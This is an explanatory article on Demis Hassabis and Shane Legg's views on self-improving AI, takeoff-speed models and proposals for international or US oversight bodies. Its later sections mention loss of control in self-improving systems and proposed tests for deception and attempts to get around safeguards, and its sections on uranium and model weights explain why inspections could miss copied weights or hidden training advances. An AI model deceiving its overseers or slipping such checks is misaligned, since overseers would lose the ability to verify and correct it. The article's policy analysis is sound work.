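# Google DeepMind's leaders on self-improving AI and international oversight

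## Who Hassabis and Legg are, and the institutions used as models for AI oversight

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg are two of the three founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. The company, now Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. Hassabis and Legg started it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both think AGI is close and could be dangerous. Hassabis in particular has proposed public bodies to oversee it, modeled on existing institutions in climate science, particle physics, nuclear energy and stockbroking.

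### The two founders and their present posts

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009, when Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, according to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea that human-level AI could arrive within a few decades, so it took some nerve to announce it as a goal. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes Hassabis stalling on stage at a conference in August 2010, just before he told the audience he would talk about ways to build AGI.

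Hassabis is the better known of the two, mostly because of two systems. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first computer program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 solved the fifty-year-old problem of predicting a protein's structure, according to the biographical note to Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). AlphaFold 2 earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

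Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), though many articles still give him that title. He is now chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, runs daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The change somewhat affects how much weight Hassabis's statements carry. He was still head of the lab when he proposed a US standards body in July 2026. Since August he has spoken as a chairman concerned with AGI strategy and science, while Kavukcuoglu manages the models that such a body would test.

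Legg's role has changed less. He was DeepMind's chief scientist from the beginning and became chief AGI scientist in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its other large AI group, Google Brain. He still had that title in September 2026. His doctoral thesis was called "Machine Super Intelligence". At DeepMind he has led the technical AGI safety team, which works to make powerful systems behave as their makers intend. In 2023 he told TIME he saw a 70% chance that he and others would solve that problem by 2028.

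### What they mean by AGI, and when they expect it

Legg also came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" independently in 2002, after the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, his former boss. He now distinguishes between levels of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which draws on a December 2025 interview, describes "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. "Full AGI" could do everything human minds have managed, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Superintelligence would go beyond that. Legg also proposed a test for whether a system has reached AGI. The system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with access to its every detail must spend months looking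 for a weak spot and fail to find one.

Hassabis uses the word for the higher grade, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has suggested an "Einstein test" for it, as Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A system would pass if, knowing only what physicists knew in about 1911, it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The company's 2025 safety paper uses yet another threshold, the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

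The definitions matter when comparing the two men's forecasts. Legg has long kept to 2028. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by that year, a figure he says he first reached about a decade earlier while working as a software engineer. In December 2025 he again gave 50% by 2028, this time for minimal AGI, with full AGI three to six years later. Hassabis shortened his estimate during 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 traced these changes in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

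Hassabis and Legg mean different things by AGI, though both give dates around 2028 or 2029. Under the more demanding definition, Hassabis now expects AGI by about the end of the decade, while Legg's figures point to the early 2030s. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since Legg's figures are ten months older and AI advanced quickly in those months. In September 2026, he told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had arrived.

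### The 2023 statement and the DeepMind Institute

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg both signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind's main rivals, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement contains no estimate of the probability and no policy, which is partly why so many people who disagree about both could sign it. The signatures are good evidence that Hassabis and Legg take the danger seriously, but they don't show which remedy either man prefers.

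On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate about AGI. Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) that its three directors are Hassabis; Legg, who is also managing editor; and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Curi quotes them in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026) as saying they started it because society needs a broad debate before it can reach a consensus on what to do about AGI. They added that the contributors "will not always agree".

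According to a disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's website, the essays there are conversation starters that reflect their authors' own ideas and should not be read as Google's official view. One of the five essays is Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body, which he first posted on X. It is the most detailed plan for oversight that anyone at the top of the company has put forward, but its appearance on the site does not make it Google's plan.

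### Why self-improvement raises a question of oversight

In the essay that launched the Institute, the three directors listed cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns and "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" as a future one. The process behind that future concern is called recursive self-improvement. AI helps build better AI, which is more help in building the next one, and people do less of the work each time. The work consists of writing code, thinking of experiments, running them, and using the results to decide what to try next.

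A toy calculation shows why self-improving AI could be hard to check. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The generations then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and however many there are, the total never reaches 24 months. An outside body that needs three months to test a model could keep up at first, but it would finish testing the second generation just as the third appeared, and every later model would be obsolete before its testing was done. If a legislature started work on a law when the first generation was begun and took two years to pass it, every generation would already have been built.

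In real development, the intervals could stop shrinking for any of several reasons: experiments take time to run, chips are scarce, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. But the argument depends only on development speeding up while testing and lawmaking stay at their present pace, not on the intervals halving.

The people who do AI research also act as a check on it, because they see odd results, argue about them and sometimes complain in public. As AI takes over their work, fewer people can notice problems, and outsiders lose their best source of information about what happens inside a company.

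One country also can't easily do the checking alone. Manyika told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis" when the whole world will use the technology. This explains the interest in existing institutions, three of them international, that already assess, share, inspect or regulate something difficult.

### The IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells governments what scientists know about the climate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and nearly every government in the world belongs to it. Hundreds of scientists assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and state how much confidence each finding deserves. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until all of them accept it. Governments pay for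 a small secretariat through voluntary contributions, but the scientists who write the assessments receive no salary from the IPCC.

Line-by-line approval is laborious, but a government that has agreed to the wording finds it awkward to dispute the science afterwards. However, the IPCC cannot tell any country to cut its emissions, and by its own rules it does not recommend policies. A full cycle of its reports takes five to seven years, longer than Hassabis now expects AGI to take to arrive.

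### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share the cost of particle accelerators that none of them wanted to pay for alone. It now has about twice as many members. They contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year in total, in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Thousands of physicists from universities around the world use its main instrument, the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around.

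A shared laboratory is attractive for AI because it gives countries less reason to race each other. But CERN has authority only over what happens at CERN. It had no say when the United States started building a larger collider in Texas, where tunnelling was under way in the early 1990s, or when Congress cancelled the project in 1993 because of its cost. CERN has a near-monopoly on the highest-energy physics because the machines are expensive and make no profit, whereas frontier AI has a great deal of commercial and military value. CERN's publication rule would also be hard to apply to AI, because openness is riskier for a model that could help someone make a weapon than for research on the Higgs boson.

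### The IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, is the only one of the three international bodies that sends inspectors into other people's facilities. It was founded in 1957, and its member states fund its regular budget of more than €400 million a year through assessed contributions. Most of its power to inspect comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

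The core of an inspection is bookkeeping. For a given plant and period, inspectors work out a quantity with the name "material unaccounted for":

MUF = (B + R − S) − E

Here B is the stock at the beginning, R is what the plant received, S is what it shipped out, and E is the stock inspectors measure at the end. Say a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. The books show 105 kg. If the measured stock is 104.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is missing, and the inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain it. They mainly look for a loss of 8 kg, the amount of plutonium the agency thinks could be enough for a first bomb. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits.

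International Atomic Energy Agency inspections rely on what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information, but only in states that choose to accept it.

The IAEA also cannot impose serious penalties. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto, but governments decide what happens next. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, even though the agency had warned of the danger in good time.

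### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation that regulates roughly 3,000 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers in the United States. It writes rules, sets qualifying exams, inspects firms' books, and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The firms fund it through fees, not taxes. Because an industry that funds its own regulator has an interest in lenient regulation, Congress gave a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), authority over FINRA. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

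FINRA has power because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. That power has legal limits because FINRA is not part of the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA also has authority only over its members. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA did not oversee. FINRA has no authority over a firm in London or Shanghai that does no business in the United States.

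### Uranium and model weights

The IAEA's accounting method would not detect the copying of an AI model, although the nuclear comparison is the one people make most readily. The IAEA's equation works because matter is conserved, so stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store. An AI model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored as a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so B, R, S and E in the equation all stay the same, and an inspector would calculate that nothing was missing.

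Chips are easier to track. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of specialised processors in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the processors and meter the power, which is probably the best hope for an IAEA-like body. But while physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. A limit on chips that was safe one year might therefore be too high two years later.

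Those methods are also the hardest thing to detect from outside. A uranium enrichment plant is a large building full of centrifuges, and it leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab. A better way to train a model may be a few hundred lines of code. If an AI system wrote and tested that code overnight on computers the company already owned, the company's electricity use would look normal.

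## What they say about AI speeding up its own research

Hassabis and Legg both think that AI may one day improve itself without human help, but neither claims to know how fast it would improve. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Good's prediction that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Hassabis has mostly discussed whether AI can do every part of the research needed to improve itself. Legg has said less on the subject and focused more on speed.

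### Hassabis on AlphaEvolve and fast takeoff in 2025

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to improve computer programs. A person supplies a program and a way of scoring it. The models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version, then builds on the best ones. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, a small example of AI helping to build AI.

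At Google's developer conference that month, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether the company was trying to cause an intelligence explosion. Hassabis replied that it was not trying to cause an uncontrolled one, and described AlphaEvolve as an interesting first experiment. He compared it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess within a day by playing against itself. AlphaZero had shown that self-improvement works in a game with fixed rules, but Hassabis thought it remained to be seen whether anything similar would work in the messier real world.

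A few weeks later he discussed a "hard takeoff" with Steven Levy of *WIRED*. If an AGI could write its own successors very quickly, he said, a company with a lead of a few days might suddenly be far ahead of its competitors. He thought progress could also be more gradual, in which case a small lead would hardly matter. Companies that believe in a hard takeoff have the strongest reason to race, and inspectors would have only days to act if one happened.

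### The Davos debate with Dario Amodei

Hassabis went into more detail on 20 January 2026, when he appeared with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Amodei expected that models good at coding and AI research would help produce the next generation of models, which would speed up development of the one after that. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), he said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. He conceded that chip manufacturing and training time would not speed up so easily, but he found it very hard to see the whole process taking longer than a few years.

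Hassabis was less sure that the loop could "actually close without a human in the loop". His main reason was that AI improves fastest where it can check its own answers. A computer can run a program or check a proof quickly, but a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it. He also thought AI lacked what he considers the highest form of scientific creativity, the ability to come up with a good question, theory or hypothesis rather than solve a problem someone else has posed. He said there might be "one or two missing ingredients", though he expected AI to have them eventually.

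Later in the session he said it was unknown whether the loop could be fully closed, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He thought it possible, but said that in some fields it might require AGI first. If so, self-improvement could not produce AGI in those fields and would matter mainly afterwards. Robots and other hardware might also limit the speed. If self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods" by itself, he expected researchers to need other advances, such as world models (internal simulations of how the world behaves) and continual learning (learning that continues after training ends).

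The two men disagreed less than it may seem. Both expected coding to come first, and Amodei thought their timelines differed mainly over how fast the loop would close on coding. Hassabis's point about chemistry is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon automate all of science, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can automate AI research, most of which happens on computers. Results in AI research can also be hard to check, though, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing at full size is expensive.

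Hassabis said twice that self-improving systems carry risks, but at Davos he did not explain which risks were specific to them. The dangers he described apply to powerful AI generally: bad actors could repurpose it, and competing projects could race until nobody has time to make the systems safe. He considered technical safety a very tractable problem, given enough time and collaboration. He said a slower pace would be "better for the world", and he has also said he would support a pause if everyone else did.

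### "Soft self-improvement"

By May 2026 Hassabis was calling the present stage "soft self-improvement". He told Axios that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, were making engineers much more productive. AI systems were not yet getting better on their own. In the same interview, reported in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said of systems that materially accelerate their own development: "All the leading labs are quite focused on that." He expected clear gains in the speed of research and again mentioned risks without specifying them. He has come closest to naming one in the September essay that launched the DeepMind Institute, where he, Legg and Manyika mention loss of control.

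The distinction matters because speeding up only part of the research limits the overall gain. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes up half of a research project and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the other half. In a closed loop, AI does that half too, so this limit no longer applies.

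The boundary between the two stages is vague, though. An engineer who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them is formally in the loop but checks very little. Hassabis has not said what share of decisions people would have to give up before he stopped calling self-improvement soft.

He also told Axios that he had deliberately used some terms that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. He had just told the conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". That phrase is poor evidence of how close he thinks a closed loop is. His remark about soft self-improvement is better evidence because it describes what engineers were already doing.

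### Legg on takeoff speed

Legg's fullest personal answer on takeoff speed is from 2011, when he replied to emailed questions about the risks of AI. One question was how likely a human-level AGI was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no probabilities. He thought the people who understood the system would probably be the ones to scale it up to significantly above human level, and that the machine would then be likely to improve itself. He wrote that this self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible". His reason for doubt was that even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from additional computing power.

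He would not give even a range for takeoff speed, though in the same answers he put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

Since then Legg has said little in his own name about how fast self-improvement would go. His 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was mostly about when AGI would arrive and how to make it safe. He said that containing a very capable system might not work for long, and that it was better to build one that reasons well about ethics from the beginning. This suggests he would not rely on people being able to interrupt a closed loop, though he was not predicting that one would happen.

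In his December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, where he discussed minimal and full AGI, Legg argued that human intelligence is nowhere near the upper limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use 200 megawatts, ten million times as much. Signals travel at about 30 metres a second in the brain and can travel at close to the speed of light in a data centre, also about ten million times as fast. This is a strong argument that AI can go well beyond human level, but it doesn't show how long that would take. Legg's forecast of three to six years between minimal and full AGI is a better guide to his view of the speed. That would be fast for most technologies, but far slower than the hours or days in the 2011 question.

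### The feedback argument in the 2025 safety paper

Legg has said more on this subject as a co-author than alone. He is an author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, and Hassabis is not. In section 3.4, Legg and his co-authors consider how recursive self-improvement could accelerate AI progress. They do not predict this, but they consider it plausible enough that the company should plan for it.

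They take the terms "foom" and "fizzle" from Ege Erdil and colleagues, who study the economics of AI. In a "foom", an improvement in AI software leads to a proportionally larger improvement in what AI research then produces, so progress accelerates. In a "fizzle", the improvement that follows is proportionally smaller, so progress slows, though it need not stop.

Legg and his co-authors give three reasons to plan for a foom: some economists find very rapid growth plausible, the returns to software research may be high enough to cause it, and surveys of AI researchers are consistent with it.

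The economic work they cite includes a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Its median estimate is three years between AI that can do 20% of human cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do about 100%. In the model, "effective compute", which counts better software as extra computing power, grows ten-thousandfold over those three years.

They also cite economists who disagree. William Nordhaus asked how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs to production, and concluded in 2021 that growth rates of 20% a year were a century or more away. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.9% to US output over ten years. Both were writing about the whole economy, but a company can automate its own research without automating most of the economy. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few laboratories while national output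 barely changed. Nordhaus's concern still applies to AI research, though. If AI can replace researchers but not the chips and experiments they need, chips and experiments will limit how fast the research goes.

The claim about software rests on a standard model of how research produces growth:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Legg and his co-authors suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so research effort rises in proportion to A. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research". If r is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and, in the model, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson calls this a "software-only singularity".

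Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory and computing power is not a constraint. Each doubling of cumulative research yields r doublings of software quality, so the AI researchers then work 2^r times as fast. But the next doubling requires twice as much research, so it takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last.

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the previous one. If the first took twelve months, the next three would take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the total would stay below 41 months however many doublings followed. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long, so after a first doubling of twelve months, the next three would take about 17, 24 and 34 months. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation does not by itself cause an explosion.

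Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues had their best data for computer chess, where they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If r is 0.83, each doubling would take about 12% longer than the last, and progress would fizzle. But this estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out a foom. In computer vision and several other fields, the median estimates were above 1, though not by a statistically significant margin.

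Legg and his co-authors point out that the model is too simple in two ways. It leaves out the need for large experiments, which makes its estimate of speed too high, and it holds the stock of chips fixed, which makes the estimate too low.

The survey evidence is weaker. In a series of surveys beginning in 2016, most AI researchers thought there was about an even chance or better that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. But their median probability of explosive growth within two years was only 20%, and nobody has observed the event they were predicting. Surveys can show that experts take the possibility seriously, but they don't help much in measuring r.

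The paper's conclusion does not depend on a precise estimate. Legg and his co-authors think AI will have to speed up safety work as well, because progress might accelerate sharply and leave people very little time to react to each new danger. Using AI this way makes sense for a company, but it makes outsiders' work harder, because they would have to assess the AI that does the checking as well as the AI it checks.

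### How the views compare with the evidence

AlphaEvolve shows that AI can already slightly improve the process that produces it. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The system also sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller than the speedup because the kernel accounted for only a small part of training, probably about a twentieth. A 1% cut would save less than a day on a 90-day training run.

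For a company of Google's size those savings are worth a lot of money, but they are far too small to cause a takeoff unless many more follow. People also chose the problems and supplied the scoring. AlphaEvolve's results therefore support Hassabis's claim at Davos that AI does best where a computer can check the answer, but they are little evidence of whether AI can decide what to work on.

Frequent failures also do little harm in AlphaEvolve, because its scoring discards bad attempts. Much research has no such score. In that research, an agent that succeeds at half its tasks is useful if a person checks the results, and much less useful if nobody does. If a project needed ten tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, an agent that could not detect or repair its own failures would finish about one project in 1,000. With an 80% chance of success on each task, it would still finish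 only about one in nine. Real agents notice many of their mistakes, so this example exaggerates the problem, but it shows why soft self-improvement can be valuable long before the loop closes.

AI has already made substantial progress in mathematics, where Hassabis expected automation to be easier. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples of what AI can do at high cost, including a proof that OpenAI's models produced about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. People had posed the question, and a computer can check a formal proof. Such results don't resolve Hassabis's doubt about whether AI can come up with original questions, but they show how far it can get without that ability.

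The best evidence that soft self-improvement can already be substantial is about Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. If so, that help accounted for 0.8 of the two years of progress, and everything else accounted for 1.2.

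There are good reasons to treat METR's estimate with some caution. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public. METR itself stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, AI can nearly double the pace of progress while people are still making the decisions, and an overseer who waited until AI could improve itself without people would miss that speedup.

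### Other routes beyond AGI

Self-improvement is one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein (2026) lists in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay that the DeepMind Institute published on 19 November. The others are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among many AI agents. *From AGI to ASI*, a longer paper by Genewein, Legg and twelve others, treats the routes as compatible, so that progress on one can speed up the rest.

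Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about 11-fold each year, with better hardware multiplying it by 1.5, greater spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by 9 instead of 3, and total growth would be about 34-fold a year.

Their definition of self-improvement also covers more than better code. AI can produce data and tools that make the next model more capable, and groups of AI agents can divide up work and reinvest what they save. An inspector who monitored only how much code AI wrote would therefore miss some of the self-improvement.

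Genewein and colleagues are almost as uncertain as Legg was in 2011 about whether the loop would run away. They think self-improvement could accelerate explosively, stop fairly quickly or do anything in between, and there is no historical precedent for estimating the odds. One likely obstacle, similar to the one Hassabis described at Davos, is that nobody knows how to score general ability quickly and reliably once it exceeds the human level. Without such a score, the process might stall or go wrong. Experiments and chip manufacturing would also take time, however fast the AIs doing the research could think.

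Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much AI research is done by AI, which they consider a fairly modest measure with potentially large benefits. They also list a deliberate slowdown, including limits set by regulators, among the things that could hold AI back. They warn that economic pressure and international competition might override a slowdown, especially while the world lacks effective oversight and enforcement.

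## Hassabis's proposals for oversight, 2023 to 2026

Hassabis has proposed ways to provide that missing oversight since 2023. His early plans were for international bodies, but his latest and most detailed plan, from July 2026, is for an American one.

### The 2023 sequence

Hassabis described his first plan in an interview with The Guardian, a week before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis, urges senior executive*, quotes him as wanting to start with something like the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments, and then "build up from there". He hoped an international laboratory for AI safety research, similar to CERN, would follow. After that, there would "maybe" one day be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI projects.

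The steps run from the easiest for governments to accept to the hardest. A scientific report commits them to very little, a laboratory costs money, and an auditor needs access to places that companies and armies would rather keep private. Such a sequence can be slow. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and it took until 2015 for nearly every country to agree to set itself an emissions target. Hassabis himself cited climate change as an example of a delay that the world must not repeat with AI. But in 2023 he thought AGI was still a long way off, so a slow start looked less risky than it does now.

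Hassabis said that none of these three institutions was "directly applicable" to AI, though existing institutions offered valuable lessons. He also imagined that a model might earn a safety mark, like the British Kitemark for product quality, by passing 1,000 or even 10,000 tests. His 2026 proposal is closer to this idea than to any of the three institutions.

### Four models from a 2023 paper

Three months before the interview, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had worked through similar ideas in more detail. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind. Neither Hassabis nor Legg was among them. They described four possible institutions:

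- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the IPCC does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they did. Its precedents include the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines.
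- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on safety, with CERN as a precedent.

Hassabis's sequence has a rough counterpart to each of these except the Collaborative. Ho and colleagues were more explicit than he was about what could go wrong. The IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas a commission on AI would have little research to assess on the risks of advanced systems. A safety laboratory might struggle to get access to the companies' best models, and it could do harm by drawing safety researchers away from those companies.

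They also pointed out that monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Countries could report on themselves, an outside body could check whether national regulators were doing their job, or inspectors could visit large data centres. It is harder to get countries to agree to more intrusive monitoring. Waiting would also make monitoring harder, because the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and inspectors would have far more projects to find.

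### A CERN for AGI

In 2023 Hassabis had proposed a laboratory that would study safety while companies went on building AI, but by February 2025 he wanted the laboratory to build AGI. In a conversation with Amodei in Paris, which Gee (2026) transcribes in *Letters #314/315*, he said he hoped for a "CERN for AGI", an international collaboration on the last few steps towards building the first AGIs. He also wanted an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor projects and distinguish the sensible ones from those taking more risks. He said the governing body would ideally be something like the UN, but geopolitics made that seem not "very possible".

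Hassabis gives two reasons for going beyond national rules. AI systems can spread around the world wherever people build them, he told Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, so countries need common standards for how to build them, what goals to give them and how to use them. A country with strict rules would still be exposed to a dangerous system from somewhere else. He also said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that oversight "has to be international" because otherwise nations will compete.

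This is a good argument for wanting an agreement, but it doesn't make one likely, as Hassabis acknowledged in the same interview. He said international rules seemed very difficult for the world to achieve, adding, "Just look at climate." The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. In June he again called for international cooperation but said it looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", according to AFP's *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025).

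Hassabis was even more pessimistic about climate change when he spoke to Perrigo that April. He did not expect collective action to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, and thought new technology would have to solve the problem. This view is awkward for his proposals because his first model for AI oversight was the IPCC. New technology can make clean energy cheaper, but it is less clear that it could replace an agreement meant to control the technology itself.

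These proposals are Hassabis's own. Legg does not seem to have called for a CERN- or IAEA-like body.

### The conditional pause

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if every other major AI company in the world were willing to join. "I think so," he replied, and then described his CERN-like project. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes this answer along with the writer Robert Wright's criticism that it was pretty easy to say, because nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon.

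Wright has a point, but Hassabis had said openly that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. Minimum standards are much less than a worldwide halt, so he may have been asking for something more achievable than the question suggested.

How much an inspectorate could help depends on why the others are racing. If they would all rather slow down, and race only because each fears being the only one to stop, inspectors could solve the problem by showing each what the rest were doing. But if some would keep racing even when sure that everyone else had stopped, someone would need the power to penalise them. Hassabis's answer suggests that he would stop if the others did. An IAEA-like body could reassure people like him, but it could do little about a government that would rather win than slow down.

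Amodei proposed a narrower solution in his Davos debate with Hassabis. He said that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach, so the United States should stop selling it advanced chips. According to Gee's transcript, he said that with China well behind, the pace of development would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and that he was "very confident" they could work it out. Hassabis did not take up the proposal.

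### The July 2026 essay

By summer, the United States had begun to intervene without settled rules. In June the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He had already said at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs.

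On 14 July Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it he proposes that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold to decide which models to examine. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether it was openly available. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage companies with frontier models to publish technical details, guard against hackers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

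At first, companies would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other tests would look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy. Companies would help design the early tests, but eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

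Once the testing had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before its maker could deploy the model in the US market. Hassabis thinks this step could follow quickly, but he gives no date or measure of reliability. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier labs. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so a slowdown would probably need government authority.

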